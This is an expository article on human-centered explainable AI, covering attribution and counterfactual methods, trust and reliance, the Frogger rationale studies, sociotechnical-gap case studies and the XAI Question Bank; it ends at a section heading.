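# Human-centered explainable AI

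## What explanation methods tell a user and what they leave out

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods and research for making an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. It is needed mainly for machine-learning models, which derive rules from data and often combine so many numbers that even their developers cannot follow how they produce an output. Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) starts from the people who need an explanation and their social setting rather than from the algorithm. It took shape around 2019 and 2020 in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. Liao and Varshney's (2022) survey of the approach, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, begins with the observation that a developer can disclose every detail of a model and still leave people unable to make sense of it.

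Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could describe their goals and strategies in words (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*). Earlier HCI research sorted what users want to know about a system into typical questions, and HCXAI later adopted this practice.

### The methods available by about 2019

A developer who wants an understandable system can choose a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Another option is to keep an opaque model, or "black box", and add a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the fact. Most XAI work of the late 2010s took this second approach. Explanations can be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behavior as a whole.

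The most common form of explanation was feature attribution, which lists how much each input contributed to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME makes many altered copies of a case by removing parts of the input, such as words from a text, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and the weights become the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that classified newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either belief, a fault that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

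*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods share one form, in which an explanation is a base value plus one term for each input. The paper's method, SHAP, uses the model's average output as the base. It reveals the inputs' actual values one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected output, and averages each input's shift over all possible orders. The base and the terms add up exactly to the model's output.

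A rule or tree approximation is usually global. The developer trains a readable model to imitate the opaque one. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, did this for a model of diabetes risk. They generated artificial patients, classified them with the black box, and grew a decision tree from the results. They then asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about the explanation. On one question, about which parts of the explanation applied to a certain group of patients, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from a list of rules, although the tree was much larger. Readability evidently depends on more than size, even for trained readers.

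Similar-example methods explain an output by showing the user the cases in the training data that are closest to the current one. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that a person who sees two red, round objects side by side may think the color explains the output when the model is responding to the shape.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank telling a loan applicant that it refused her at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her at £45,000. The bank can do this without disclosing anything about the model's internals. A decision usually has several counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set because the person may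 be unable to make the smallest change.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) still counted fewer methods for rules and examples than for feature importance. Most of the rule and example methods were built into a model and could not explain an existing one. Researchers also paid less attention to the intended reader of an explanation than to the explanation itself. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that only a few of the works they reviewed took the user's expertise into account, and none ran a real experiment on how long a person needs to understand an explanation.

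### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients who may deteriorate. The model adds 0.04 for each year of age, 0.5 for each earlier admission and 0.3 for each abnormal laboratory result. It compares the total with that of the average patient, who in round numbers is 60 and has one earlier admission and no abnormal results. The model flags any patient who scores at least 1.0 above that average.

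Suppose a 70-year-old patient has two earlier admissions and one abnormal result. If a model adds up weighted inputs, and those inputs are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee's method calculates each input's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

| Input | This patient | Average patient | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
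| Age | 70 | 60 | 0.04 | +0.4 |
| Earlier admissions | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Abnormal results | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total above average | | | | 1.2 |

The last column is the feature attribution. The patient scores 1.2 and gets a flag, and the extra admission contributed most.

One counterfactual for the same patient is that without the abnormal laboratory result, the score would be 0.9 and there would be no flag. It is equally true that the score would be 0.7 with one fewer admission and 0.96 at age 64, though nobody can act on either of these. The laboratory result looks more promising, but a nurse could easily read too much into the explanation. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes what the model's output depends on, not what causes things in the world. A drug that brings the laboratory value back to normal would remove the flag, whether or not it made the patient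 any safer.

To show similar examples, the developer must decide how to measure similarity. Suppose two former patients each had one abnormal result, one aged 70 with no earlier admissions and the other aged 73 with two. If the system measures distance in the raw numbers, the 70-year-old is the closer match (a distance of 2 against 3), yet that patient scores only 0.2 and had no flag. If the system first multiplies each difference by the model's weights, the 73-year-old is much closer (0.12 against 1.0), and that patient did have a flag. The nurse would not normally see which measure the developer chose.

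A global approximation might be that the model flags patients with two or more earlier admissions and an abnormal result. This rule fits the patient in the bed but fails for a 60-year-old with the same record, who scores 0.8.

### What the nurse still does not know

The hospital model is simple enough to describe fully in one sentence, so the usual worry about black boxes doesn't apply. As Lundberg and Lee write, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." The nurse has complete algorithmic transparency, meaning information about how the model works internally or reaches its outputs, but still lacks several things that matter for the decision.

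The attribution doesn't show whether the model works for patients like this one. If the patient is on dialysis, laboratory results may be abnormal nearly all the time, so the 0.3 could mean little, but the attribution would look the same. Bastani and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they compared patients from two healthcare providers. At one provider, 30% of patients had the code for unspecified high blood fats and 2% had the code for a mixed form. At the other, the shares were 18% and 19%, apparently because doctors recorded the same kind of condition differently. A model trained on one provider's records could go wrong at the other without any visible change in its explanations.

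Their diabetes tree contained a stranger pattern. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection moved a patient from high risk to low. The explanation described the model's behavior correctly but did not give the reason for it. A physician, who knew how clinics work, suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. Anyone who relied on the low rating would have withheld prevention from people who needed it.

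The nurse also does not know how colleagues responded to earlier flags of this kind. The night shift may have learned to ignore flags based on a single laboratory value, or someone may have ignored one last month and regretted it. The model's inputs do not include this history, so no analysis of the model can recover it.

A nurse who sees the score still has to decide whether to call a doctor, repeat the test, or check on the patient more often. The nurse may also have information that the model lacks, such as that the patient became confused an hour ago. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the same problem in American courts, where judges use COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine the two themselves,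 and many may not know that the seriousness is left out. A readable model at least lets users see that the information is missing, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it.

Each of these gaps is an explanation need, something a particular person wants to know about an AI system in order to do something. Existing methods address some of these needs. For example, a counterfactual shows a user how to get a different result. HCXAI researchers have systematically matched needs to methods. Liao and Varshney also count information about training data, performance and uncertainty as part of XAI in a broad sense. Information about how colleagues have used the system in the past lies outside the model. To supply it, a designer has to study the ward as a sociotechnical system, looking at people, organization and technology together.

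### Trust, reliance and faithfulness

XAI papers often give trust as the purpose of an explanation, but they define trust in different ways. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition, in which trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior that follows from the system's advice. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do.

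People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. A busy nurse who distrusts a flag may still follow it because checking it would take too long. Confusion between trust and reliance has made the literature harder to interpret. Of the studies that Scharowski and colleagues compare, one defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine, and it found that explanations increased trust. Another measured trust with a survey scale and did not find an increase.

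Appropriate reliance is a better target than more trust, because trust can be unwarranted, meaning that the information given does not justify it. Appropriate reliance means following an AI system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

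This is hard to measure. If a model's flags are right nine times in ten, a nurse who follows every flag will also be right nine times in ten, even if she cannot tell a good flag from a bad one. Her agreement with the model also doesn't show that she relied on it, since she may have reached the same judgment on her own. Many researchers therefore ask participants to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used this sequence. It lets researchers focus on cases where the person and the model initially disagreed, which are the informative ones. People may also scrutinize the model's reasoning more closely in these cases, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI system's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

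In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a text generator attached to the hospital model wrote that the patient "looks frail and has lost weight." A nurse might well find this convincing, even though the model has no input for weight. The nail-infection rule is the reverse, because it matches the model but sounds absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people have no reason to doubt it.

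An explanation can match a model's outputs without faithfully describing how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of the news organization ProPublica, which fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, so the formula could reproduce the scores while calculating them differently. She also argues that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the model could replace it. Liao and Varshney accept that approximations can mislead, but argue that a rough rule may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what a system will do. That defense is weaker in patient care, because a nurse using an explanation that fails for one patient in ten cannot tell whether it fails for the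 current patient.

Researchers still have no reliable test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls this an open validation problem because nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, and the indirect measures researchers use instead can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models. Mechanistic interpretability addresses this problem by trying to find the internal computations that produce a neural network's behavior.

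### Kinds of evidence

Whether an explanation helps is a question about a person and a machine working together, and Mueller and colleagues accordingly recommend measuring their joint performance and not only that of either one. HCXAI researchers have used several kinds of study, which support different conclusions:

- A conceptual argument can expose a mistaken goal or a missing distinction, but not how often the mistake does harm.
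- A collection of users' questions maps what people want to know, without testing whether the answers would help them.
- Interviews bring out reasons and working conditions that researchers had not thought of, as far as people remember and report them accurately.
- A design scenario, in which participants respond to a mock-up, can reveal what they would value in a system before anyone builds it, though not how they would use it on a working day.
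- An experiment that assigns people at random to different explanations can show that an explanation changed their decisions, at least for the people and the task in question; in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven simulated the AI system.
- Field observation shows what people do with explanations at work, where many causes act at once and are hard to separate.
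- A literature review can establish how common a practice or a result is among published studies, and it inherits their weaknesses.

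## The argument that explanations depend on who receives them

HCXAI began as a conceptual argument. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) named the approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI* and started from the question "explainable to whom?", which the phrase "explainable AI" leaves open. They wanted researchers to settle this first because the answer determines what an explanation must contain, what data a researcher can collect to build it, and how best to word the reasons. For example, an engineer and a passenger may both want to know why a self-driving car braked. The engineer might need the sensor readings, while the passenger might only want to know that a child stepped into the road.

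The other half of the argument is that people rarely use an important AI system alone, and they answer to others in their organization for what they do with it. Ehsan and Riedl imagine an engineer who rents computing capacity for a company's online services. Renting too little may crash the services, and renting too much wastes money. An AI system recommends an amount and explains it with data on past usage. The engineer may understand this explanation and still hesitate, because colleagues who depend on the services will hold the engineer responsible. An explanation of the algorithm is therefore only part of what the engineer needs. Knowing that those colleagues had endorsed the recommendation might help more than further detail about the algorithm.

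Few people would dispute that an engineer and a passenger need different information, but whether information about colleagues improves decisions is an empirical question. Ehsan and Riedl relied mostly on their own ongoing work to support that claim. They wrote that an organization's culture strongly affected people's confidence in acting on AI recommendations, however well the system explained them, but gave no figures.

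Before Ehsan and Riedl's paper, the computer scientist Tim Miller had urged XAI researchers to learn from the social sciences how people explain things to one another. Liao and Varshney trace the human-centered XAI community to several works, including that paper and a 2019 framework, discussed below, based on the psychology of reasoning.

### Questioning what a field takes for granted

Ehsan and Riedl took their method from Critical Technical Practice, which the AI researcher Phil Agre set out in 1997. It has four steps:

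1. Identify the assumptions and metaphors at the core of a field.
2. Notice what researchers neglect when they work within those assumptions.
3. Move the neglected matter to the center.
4. Build technology that reflects it.

Agre applied this to the AI research of his time, which treated thinking as abstract reasoning. His approach centered on the body and the situation in which an agent acts.

Ehsan and Riedl questioned the assumption in XAI that explainability is a property of the model. They suggested that it might depend partly or wholly on the person interpreting the model. They also questioned the habit of designing explanations to win the user's agreement. No model is always right, so a tool that detects fake news, for example, might serve people better by making them reasonably skeptical and letting them disagree with it.

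Two older design methods would put this into practice. Value-sensitive design systematically takes human values into account when designing technology, partly through structured exercises with the people the technology affects. Participatory design gives future users a share of the decisions at every stage, which reduces the designers' power over them.

Ehsan and Riedl sketch how this might work in a hospital where an AI system decides the order in which radiologists read scans. A bad ordering could delay a report or cause a trauma patient to be overlooked. A conventional XAI team might explain each ranking and check whether the radiologists accept it. Under Critical Technical Practice, the team would first ask whether acceptance is the right goal. Under value-sensitive design, the team would look for conflicts between what the hospital's administrators, insurers and radiologists want from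 the system. With participatory design, the radiologists might decide they need a quick way to challenge a ranking more than a longer explanation of it.

This work is slow because researchers have to fit in with the radiologists' schedules and win agreement at several levels of the hospital. Ehsan and Riedl also asked how to evaluate an explanation meant to encourage reflection instead of acceptance, and left the question open.

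### A network that gave reasons for a game player's moves

The paper's case study used the video game *Frogger*, in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. The researchers trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by rewards. A separate neural network produced the explanations by translating the state of the game and the agent's latest move into an English sentence.

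*Rationalization* (2017) introduced the idea of explaining an agent's behavior "as if a human had performed the behavior." Twelve people played the game and gave reasons for their moves, which produced 225 pairs of actions and reasons. These were too few to train a network, so the researchers used them to write a grammar that generated more sentences. In an automatic test, the network matched the expected sentences better than simple baselines did. Then 53 people watched videos of three agents, each with a different style of explanation, and they found the network's explanations the most satisfying.

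Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the artificial sentences with natural speech. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud. Speech-recognition software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. The researchers collected more than 2,000 pairs from 60 people and trained two versions of the network. The "focused-view" version received only the seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog that the agent used to play. The "complete-view" version received the whole board, and its explanations were longer and referred more to future moves. For one jump to the left, the focused-view network wrote, "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The complete-view network added that the logs further up looked unlikely to arrive in time.

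Two user studies followed. In the first, 128 people rated explanations of five moves on whether they inspired confidence in the agent, seemed human, justified the move, and helped people understand it. The network's explanations scored well above ones picked at random from the players' recordings, but below the best human ones. As Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged, the random explanations were easy to beat, and doing so mainly showed that the network did not produce nonsense. In the second study, 65 people compared the two versions. Most had more confidence in an agent that gave complete-view explanations (48 to 15). Most also preferred these explanations from a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

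Ehsan and Riedl present this history as an example of technology and knowledge of users developing together. Participants' comments suggested that people with a technical background judged the explanations differently from others, which led the researchers to ask more about who the user is. However, the studies were not designed to compare these groups. Each participant also watched videos alone with nothing at stake, so the case study provides little evidence about the organizational half of the argument. Ehsan and Riedl concede that a game does not represent real-world systems, but they consider it risky to test explanations in critical settings before understanding how people respond to them.

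### When the reasons are not the agent's reasons

Ehsan and colleagues called the network's sentences "rationales" and acknowledged that a rationale does not necessarily reveal how the agent decided. The agent chose moves by looking up learned values in a table, while the network had learned what human players tend to say in similar positions. The training did not link the reasons given in a rationale to the values in the table.

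The mismatch was greater in the complete-view version, because its rationales drew on parts of the screen that the agent did not consider. The agent considered only a window of seven squares centered on the frog, which extends three squares in each direction, so a complete-view rationale could mention a truck five squares away that played no part in the agent's choice. Most people had more confidence in the agent with the complete-view version.

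The researchers took the moves in the videos from human players and had the network explain them. One participant said the complete-view rationales gave a much better picture of why the agent was making its decisions, although the agent had made none of those decisions. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the studies measured whether the rationales were plausible, not whether they were faithful.

Ehsan and colleagues defend rationales on several grounds. People communicate well by giving plausible reasons for what they do, even though they can't access the brain processes behind their choices. Someone without technical training may get nothing from seeing the agent's internals. Rationales are also fast enough for a person and a machine working together in real time, and a developer can add a more technical explanation where necessary. The researchers dropped the earlier name, "rationalization,"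 partly because it suggests making excuses.

This defense is strongest when people can check a rationale against what they see and little depends on the true cause of the system's action. If a robot steps aside and mentions an approaching truck, a bystander can look for the truck. The comparison with human reasons is weaker, because people can question each other's reasons and hold each other to them. Users could not contest the Frogger rationales or ask for different ones, which Ehsan and colleagues list as a limitation.

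The rationale fails when someone wants to find a fault, because it does not record the agent's reasoning and they could start the repair in the wrong place. After a mistake, one participant preferred the complete-view style because it would let them fix the problem within that reasoning.

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) proposes that researchers test the technical correctness of an explanation separately from how effectively it reaches people, and that they test any new way of communicating explanations with users. The Frogger studies addressed only communication. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) points out that they mainly measured how well people felt they understood a rationale, and it measured people's performance on a task instead. Designers can ask "explainable to whom?" without giving up faithfulness,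 by choosing which true facts about a model a user needs and how to word them.

### Starting from how people reason

In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) treat the user primarily as someone who reasons, sometimes badly. Their framework uses theories of human decision-making to identify which explanations people need and how explanations might reduce common biases.

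People who use mental shortcuts may misjudge how often an outcome occurs. Those affected by confirmation bias look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. These errors call for different remedies. A doctor who overestimates how common a disease is might benefit from seeing its actual frequency. A doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis too early would benefit more from evidence for the alternatives, and a list of the inputs that support the diagnosis could make the error worse. Careful reasoning can also fail, for instance when a doctor lacks knowledge of the field or relies on a badly calibrated tool.

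Wang and colleagues used the framework to build a diagnostic tool for intensive care, designing it with clinicians. *Why these Explanations?*, a companion position paper by Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), proposed strategies for choosing explanations depending on whether the aim is better understanding, trust or decisions.

This approach is easier to test than Ehsan and Riedl's. If an explanation is meant to reduce confirmation bias, researchers can give it to one group of doctors and withhold it from another, then count how many in each group abandon a wrong diagnosis. A co-design exercise does not provide such a test, since clinicians can help design a tool and like it without reasoning any better when they use it. The framework is less useful, though, for the engineer in the earlier example, who may reason soundly but fear being blamed for a mistake.

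### Charting the sociotechnical gap

Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) tried to turn the argument about organizations into a procedure in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*. They borrowed the idea of a sociotechnical gap from Mark Ackerman, who in 2000 described a divide between what people need socially from a system and what the technology can support. Designers can never close this gap for good, because people's needs are subtle and keep changing while software is rigid. Ehsan and colleagues aim to understand where the gap is wide or narrow and then make partial improvements with known drawbacks.

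Their framework covers three technical topics (the data, the model and the explanations it generates) and three social ones (users' trust in the AI, what users need to act on an explanation, and the organization's values). The researchers developed it in workshops with 28 employees of a large technology company, who cut 19 suggestions to these six. Each topic comes with a few opening questions, many borrowed from documents that companies already use, because the employees objected to another questionnaire.

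The company had spent $5 million on a system that recommended prices to its sales staff. The system was 90% accurate and showed its confidence and the three most important features behind each price, yet only 10% of the sellers used it. Junior sellers felt they lacked the authority to disagree with it, and senior sellers thought they knew better. Overriding a price led to burdensome audits, so ignoring the system was easier.

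The sellers wanted to know what colleagues had done with the system's recommendations. The researchers had the sellers record their decisions on borderline cases in a shared spreadsheet, with a short reason for each, and use rose to 42%. After the company built this kind of record into the software, a feature known as social transparency, use reached 87%.

A cybersecurity company had a similar problem with a $10 million system that recommended which network ports to close. The system was 92% accurate, but fewer than 2% of the staff used it. All the analysts knew of a colleague who had lost her job after following a mistaken recommendation. One of them asked why he should trust something that had "no skin in the game." After the researchers worked through the six topics with the company, use rose to 93% within a month of the new version's release.

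In both companies, staff ignored an accurate system that came with explanations, and the reasons they gave had much to do with blame, rank and procedure. This supports the claim that explaining the algorithm can leave important obstacles in place.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. The cybersecurity company added a record of colleagues' decisions, but it also renegotiated liability with the model's supplier and changed its staff training. Any of these changes could have made analysts more willing to use the system, and Ehsan and colleagues had no comparison group to separate their effects. The spreadsheet's effect is easier to isolate because the model and its explanations did not change, although a visiting researcher's attention may also have increased use.

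Analysts who use the system more may also be accepting more of its mistakes, so higher use does not show that they rely on it appropriately. Ehsan and colleagues report, based on what staff told them, that trust became better calibrated, but they do not report how often analysts accepted correct and incorrect recommendations.

The framework also didn't settle who was responsible for each topic. When 23 employees of the cybersecurity company discussed it in a follow-up workshop, they valued the cooperation between departments, but some asked about this, and one worried that teams would pass the problems around like a "hot potato."

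### Six workshops at CHI

Much of the later discussion took place at CHI, the leading annual conference on human-computer interaction. In *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Mara and colleagues proposed the first HCXAI workshop, for May 2021. They asked who needs explanations, why, and in what setting, and hoped to produce design guidelines and evaluation methods that others could use. They repeated a complaint that XAI researchers were designing for their own intuitions, like "inmates running the asylum."

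The organizers expected about 30 participants, but the first two workshops together drew more than 220. By 2022 the discussion had turned to harm, including explanations that manipulate users. The third workshop focused more on practical measures. Its proposal, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2023), stressed people's right to understand and contest AI decisions. In 2024 the organizers asked whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal for language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The sixth workshop, held at CHI 2026 on April 13, was about AI agents, which the organizers said strained even their own frameworks.

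The basic question has stayed the same through these changes of subject. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it.

### What an argument can settle

This kind of argument can establish that a field has neglected a question, and Guidotti and colleagues' survey supports that charge for work available by 2018. It also follows that nobody can call an explanation useful without having a user and purpose in mind.

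The argument cannot show that explanations work better when they are designed around people and organizations. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) applies the idea of the sociotechnical gap to systems that advise clinicians, and warns that a system with explanations may not narrow the gap any more than one without them. A design team could consult everyone on a ward and still produce explanations that lead to worse decisions.

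Ehsan and Riedl proposed an experiment for the engineer's case. One group would receive only technical explanations, and another would also see colleagues' views. Researchers would then compare how confident the two groups felt. Colleagues can endorse a bad recommendation, so the researchers would also have to include some wrong recommendations and count how many people in each group rejected them.

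## Collecting users' questions with the XAI Question Bank

A team that asks "explainable to whom?" also has to find out what those people want to know. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) created the XAI Question Bank for this purpose. It lists typical questions that people ask about AI systems. They treated an explanation as an answer to a question, so a team can record explanation needs by writing down users' questions. They based the first version on a review of explanation methods, then extended it to about 50 questions after interviewing 20 design practitioners at IBM.

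### Matching questions to methods

Liao and colleagues started from the available techniques because they wanted to know which needs these could meet. They adopted the taxonomy in Guidotti and colleagues' survey, which separates global methods, local methods, and methods that show how the output changes with the input, and added a group for explanations by example. They left out the type of model and the stage of development, which other taxonomies also use to sort methods, because these distinctions matter to data scientists and not to users.

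They then worked out which questions each method could answer. Brian Lim and Anind Dey had earlier collected people's questions about context-aware applications (software that responds to its user's situation) and sorted them into types such as "how", "why", "why not" and "what if". These types also suited machine learning. Liao and colleagues added "how to be that" (what would have to change for the output to be different) and "how to still be this" (how much could change while the output stayed the same). Three more categories, input, output and performance, cover facts about the system. Four other XAI experts reviewed the mapping between methods and questions.

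The table applies the nine categories to the hospital model from the first section, which flags patients who may deteriorate.

| Category | A question a nurse might ask | A method that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which patients' records did the model learn from? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What does a flag mean, and what should I do about it? | Description of the output and its intended use |
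| Performance | How often are the flags right? | Accuracy figures, or the uncertainty of each prediction |
| How | What does the model consider in general? | Global feature importance, or rules or a tree that approximate the model |
| Why | Why did this patient get a flag? | Feature attribution |
| Why not | Why did the 60-year-old in the next bed not get one? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if another test comes back abnormal? | Display of how the score changes with an input |
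| How to be that | What would have to be different for the flag to go away? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How different could the patient be and still get a flag? | Rule that guarantees the same output |

The questions about changes are easy to confuse but have different answers. The 70-year-old patient scored 1.2, and the model flags patients at 1.0. Another abnormal result would raise the score to 1.5, which answers "what if". Without the existing abnormal result, the score would be 0.9, too low for a flag, which answers "how to be that". With nothing else changed, the patient would still be flagged at any age from 65 up, which answers "how to still be this". The 60-year-old had the same record and scored 0.8, so one more abnormal result would have led to a flag. A list of contributions to the 70-year-old's score answers only the "why" question, so the nurse would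 have to work out the other answers.

### What the designers reported

The 20 interviewees worked in user experience (UX) and design, where they find out what users need and negotiate with engineers over what is possible. Their products included tools for clinical decisions, supply chains and sales. In each interview, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes, the designer described a product and listed the questions its users would ask. The researchers then showed cards with the bank's questions and asked whether users raised them. When there was time, the designer also ranked the cards by priority.

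The researchers extracted 607 passages about explainability and 170 user questions from about 1,000 minutes of recordings. Of the questions, 124 (73%) fitted one of the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because they made sense only for a particular product, such as a request for the summary of an article. They grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question. Users wanted to know how the system would change over time, how they could change it, why it used a certain feature or certain data, what technical terms meant, and what other people's experiences with it had been. Ehsan and colleagues later met this last need at two companies by recording coworkers' decisions.

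The 73% may overstate how complete the original bank was. Some of the 170 questions came up outside the listing exercise, so the cards could have prompted them, and a single researcher did the coding. A question could also fit a category without matching any of its examples. Several users' questions about training data, for instance, concerned the sample size or missing data, which the original bank did not mention.

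Designers often ranked "why" questions highest. These questions came up for every product, usually after a surprising output. Users typically wanted to know why the system had not given the answer they expected, a question many explanation techniques do not address. One designer described a sales tool that used LIME. The tool could attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but it couldn't show whether a skinny cut would sell better.

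Questions about performance repeatedly ranked last, which surprised the researchers. Designers doubted that users could do much with an accuracy figure, and thought users needed to know whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose. Counterfactual questions also ranked low. The designers reported only three, although several designers saw possible uses for them, such as letting a supply-chain manager try out different plans.

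#### Why users wanted explanations

The designers gave several practical reasons for users' questions. A manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know the cause to choose a response, because a phone call might solve a small problem but not a delay caused by weather. Other users wanted to judge what the system could do and where it failed. Some wanted to work with it better. Doctors, for example, might write their notes differently if they knew how the system extracted information from those notes. People who could correct the system wanted explanations that helped them improve it. Designers also felt an ethical responsibility to explain systems that could harm people.

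Why a user asks a question affects which answer is useful. One designer worked on a tool for analyzing natural resources, and its users already reasoned by comparing sites. Similar examples could give them clues about when something had formed, unlike a description of the algorithm.

Besides motivation, Liao and colleagues identified four factors that changed which questions arose:

- The point of use mattered, with questions about training data most common during onboarding and "why" questions most common after an unexpected result.
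- Different algorithms and types of data, such as text or images, led to different questions.
- So did the decision itself, depending on its complexity, its urgency and the cost of a mistake.
- Users differed in their knowledge of AI and of the subject, their attitude to AI and their responsibilities.

Liao and colleagues did not measure how much each factor mattered. They present the factors as things for designers to look out for, and they doubt that a team can predict a user's questions from the user's role alone.

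### A design process based on users' questions

In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the bank into a four-step procedure. They developed it with 21 practitioners at a large technology company and tried it on a system the company was building with a hospital. The system used a neural network to predict patients' risk of adverse events, such as an unplanned hospital stay, so that healthcare providers could plan care for those at high risk.

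The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, five from the hospital and four from the company. The interviewers first asked how participants currently prevented adverse events and what an AI system might contribute. They then asked what participants would want to know about such a system, why, and what a good answer would look like. The interviews produced 54 questions, between 3 and 12 per person, and 37 comments on the reasons behind them.

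The participant with 12 questions had long experience with AI. She asked what a patient's main risk factors were, what had worked for patients with the same risk profile, and which medical conditions the training data covered. She wanted to know about the data and the algorithm so that she could tell when to rely more on her own clinical experience.

**Grouping the questions.** The team sorted the questions into the bank's categories, which took some translation because the clinicians used medical terms. A question about a patient's other illnesses, for example, was a "why" question about the model's features. Four categories became priorities:

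| Category | Clinicians who asked | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 of 9 | The reasons for a prediction, or a patient's risk factors |
| How to be that | 6 of 9 | How to reduce the risk |
| Input (data) | 5 of 9 | Whether the training data resembled their own patients |
| Performance | 4 of 9 | For which patients the system might work less well |

The team analyzed the reasons separately, since clinicians could ask the same question for different purposes. It arrived at five requirements. The design should help clinicians discover less obvious facts about a patient, choose the next step, decide whether a patient needs more of their time, and judge whether a prediction is reliable. It should also increase their confidence in using the system, though pursuing this alone could lead to unwarranted trust.

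**Mapping questions to methods.** Designers and engineers then chose techniques using a guide that matches each question category to kinds of explanation and to software that generates them. For "why" questions they chose feature attribution, and they reused code from an earlier project instead of LIME or SHAP. For "how to be that" questions they chose an algorithm that finds the features that would most reduce the predicted risk if changed. A pop-up window would describe the training data and mention common kinds of data missing from it.

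Questions about performance were harder to answer. The clinicians had asked which patients the system might serve badly, but the engineers doubted that they could give a useful general answer, so they decided to show the uncertainty of each prediction. This would warn a clinician about a doubtful case, but it wouldn't show whether the model did worse for a particular group, such as patients on dialysis.

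**Designing and evaluating.** The team checked its first design against the five requirements and found a serious fault. The screen's list of "risk factors to eliminate" included a past visit to the emergency department, which nobody can undo. One clinician had warned about this kind of advice in the interviews: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." The engineers changed the algorithm to stop suggesting features that cannot change. With help from medical experts, the team also linked the remaining factors to practical resources, such as vaccine information for pneumonia risk and quitting programs for smoking.

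The redesign made the advice more practical, but clinicians are asking how to reduce a patient's actual risk, and the algorithm finds changes that would reduce the model's estimate of that risk. The links to medical guidance help with this, although the algorithm still selects which factors appear on the screen.

For proprietary reasons, Liao and colleagues did not publish the final system or the last round of user research. The case shows that the process can expose a poor design early, but it provides no evidence on whether clinicians make better decisions with the resulting system.

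### Testing the bank with people who use a system

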